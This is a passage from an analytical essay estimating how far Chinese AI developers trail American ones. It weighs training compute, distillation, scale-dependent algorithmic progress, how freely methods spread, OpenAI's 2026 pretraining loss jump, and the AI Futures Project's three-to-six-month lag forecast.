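Estimates of training compute also imply a larger deficit than the lag does. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took 4.2 × 10^24 operations to train and that OpenAI's GPT-5, released three months earlier, took 6.6 × 10^25, although it labels the second figure speculative. At Scharre's rates, this 16-fold difference should mean a lag of 15 months, but OpenAI's o3 had reached Kimi K2 Thinking's score less than seven months before. Either GPT-5 used much less compute than Epoch AI estimates, or Moonshot got more capability from each operation.

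One way to do that is distillation, which means training a model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The student learns from the teacher's answers and explanations instead of discovering good ones by trial and error, so its developer pays for much less compute. The compute used to train the teacher isn't counted in the student's total. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its estimates of algorithmic progress because they would distort the relationship between compute and capability.

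If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation from American models, the lag partly reflects how long it takes to collect outputs from a new model, train on them and release the result. That could take a few months whether the cost penalty is a factor of 2 or 10. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their progress comes from distillation, and a developer can't distill a model it has no access to.

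Imported and rented American chips shorten the lag too. Chinese developers that could get them often had a cost penalty between 1 and 2, so the lag of their models doesn't show how long the lag would be with only Huawei's hardware.

Stronger unreleased American models, by contrast, make the measured lag too short. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's data include an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2. If the leading American models were three months ahead of anything public, Kimi's lag would be six months and its implied deficit would be 3.0 instead of 1.7.

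### Whether algorithmic gains depend on scale

Both delay formulas assume that a better algorithm saves the same share of compute for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that it often saves a larger share for developers with more compute, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

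First they removed improvements from a small model, such as newer optimisers and ways of normalising data inside the network, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together these improvements had cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Next they trained transformers, the design behind today's language models, and the older LSTMs that transformers replaced, each at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

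Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, both of which help more as training runs get larger.

If this is right, Scharre's wait of 28 months is too short. Researchers measured the rate of algorithmic progress while training runs were growing quickly, so it includes gains that appear only at larger scale, and a developer waiting to reproduce one particular model doesn't get all of them. Even at the rate Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, about 2.1-fold a year, offsetting a tenfold penalty would take 37 months. For very small models, of around 10^16 operations, they estimate only a 20-fold gain in about a decade. At that pace, a tenfold improvement takes roughly eight years.

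Leading Chinese developers are much larger than that. Their largest known runs use more than 10^24 operations, so they should get most of the benefit of methods that work well at scale. The evidence is also indirect, because the largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the study covers no inventions after 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lacked the data to test the question on real models. Dependence on scale probably lengthens both delays, but the effect may be modest for a developer with a third or a tenth of the frontier's compute.

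Data on released models also suggest that compute matters most at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Higher compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models. Efficiency mattered much more below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed to reach a fairly low fixed score fell 50-fold. A restricted developer can therefore reproduce older capabilities with far less compute than they first required and still find it hard to match the newest ones.

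### Whether algorithms still spread freely

Scharre's figure of two to three years also depends on restricted developers learning the new methods as soon as anyone else does. He noted in 2024 that some leading companies had begun to withhold information. If a restricted developer learned of each improvement a year late, the wait for a tenfold penalty would rise by 12 months, to 40 months. The lag would rise by only about 5 months, to 18 months, because the developer's training compute would keep growing in the meantime.

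Up to early 2025, the evidence favours Scharre's assumption. Mertens and colleagues separated progress shared across the field from the advantages of particular developers. Shared progress alone made compute 7.5 times as effective in about 20 months, doubling its effectiveness roughly every seven months, slightly faster than Scharre assumed. They also found large proprietary advantages, mainly among smaller models, with some developers using compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. These advantages include the use of stronger "teacher models", so they may partly reflect distillation rather than secret knowledge.

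Chinese developers don't seem to have been behind in efficiency. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used almost the same training compute and came out within two weeks of each other in mid-2025. The version of Qwen that reasons before answering scored 145, and gpt-oss scored 140.

Much of what spreads may be data instead of algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the public training recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Anyone can download a public dataset, but a company can keep its own data private much more easily than it can stop researchers from taking ideas to their next employer. Distillation partly gets around this secrecy, because a strong model's outputs are good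 training data.

A sudden improvement at OpenAI in 2026 raised the possibility that important methods no longer spread. In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code, after the first and largest stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

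At the new pace, the same lag in time means a larger gap in loss. A developer three months behind OpenAI would have trailed by about 0.006 in loss before the break and by 0.039 after it. If the acceleration came from methods that only OpenAI knows, restricted developers can't copy them until they leak, and both delays get longer.

There is a less dramatic explanation for the jump. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and released two years of ordinary research at once, along with larger training runs. Mowshowitz likewise sees little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. On this view, part of the jump came from OpenAI catching up on delayed work, and OpenAI needn't have a secret that its competitors lack. The jump may also be partly a measurement artefact, because the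 test set was small and OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens.

Loss measures only part of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning, which loss does not capture, as Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that two broader capability indices show no break in trend, and that METR suspects models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

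If OpenAI's newer methods had stayed secret and mattered a lot, open-weight models should have fallen further behind during 2026. They were about four months behind on average, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was three months behind in December. This is some evidence that useful methods still spread within months, though distillation could produce the same lag without anyone learning how OpenAI trained its models.

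### The forecast of a three-to-six-month lag

The AI Futures Project forecast in 2025 that China would stay three to six months behind the United States through 2028. It expected algorithms to spread easily, because developers learn by reading published papers, using one another's models and hiring one another's staff. In its scenario, China also steals American algorithmic secrets and finished models. The project doubted that more Chinese researchers would make up for a shortage of chips, because testing new ideas takes compute as well as people.

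The AI Futures Project forecast such a short lag, even though the United States had five times as much computing power, because it expected China to concentrate its chips. It assumed that from 2026 China would pool two thirds of them in a single national project, while American chips were divided among many companies. The national project would have 10% of the world's advanced AI computing power, against 15–20% for the leading American company. At Scharre's rates, a deficit of 1.5- to 2-fold means a lag of about two to four months, near the lower end of the forecast.

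Without concentration, the same method gives a much longer lag. The AI Futures Project put DeepSeek's share of the world's advanced compute at barely 1% and Google's at about 15%. A 15-fold deficit would leave DeepSeek 15 months behind.

The forecast has held up well so far, but apparently not through the predicted national project to pool China's computing power. In 2026, the best Chinese models were within the forecast range or close to it, even though ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meituan were still buying chips or training models separately. Distillation, efficient training and access to American chips are more likely explanations. American companies and the US government can restrict distillation and chip access, so the short lag could be less durable than one achieved by pooling China's own computing power.
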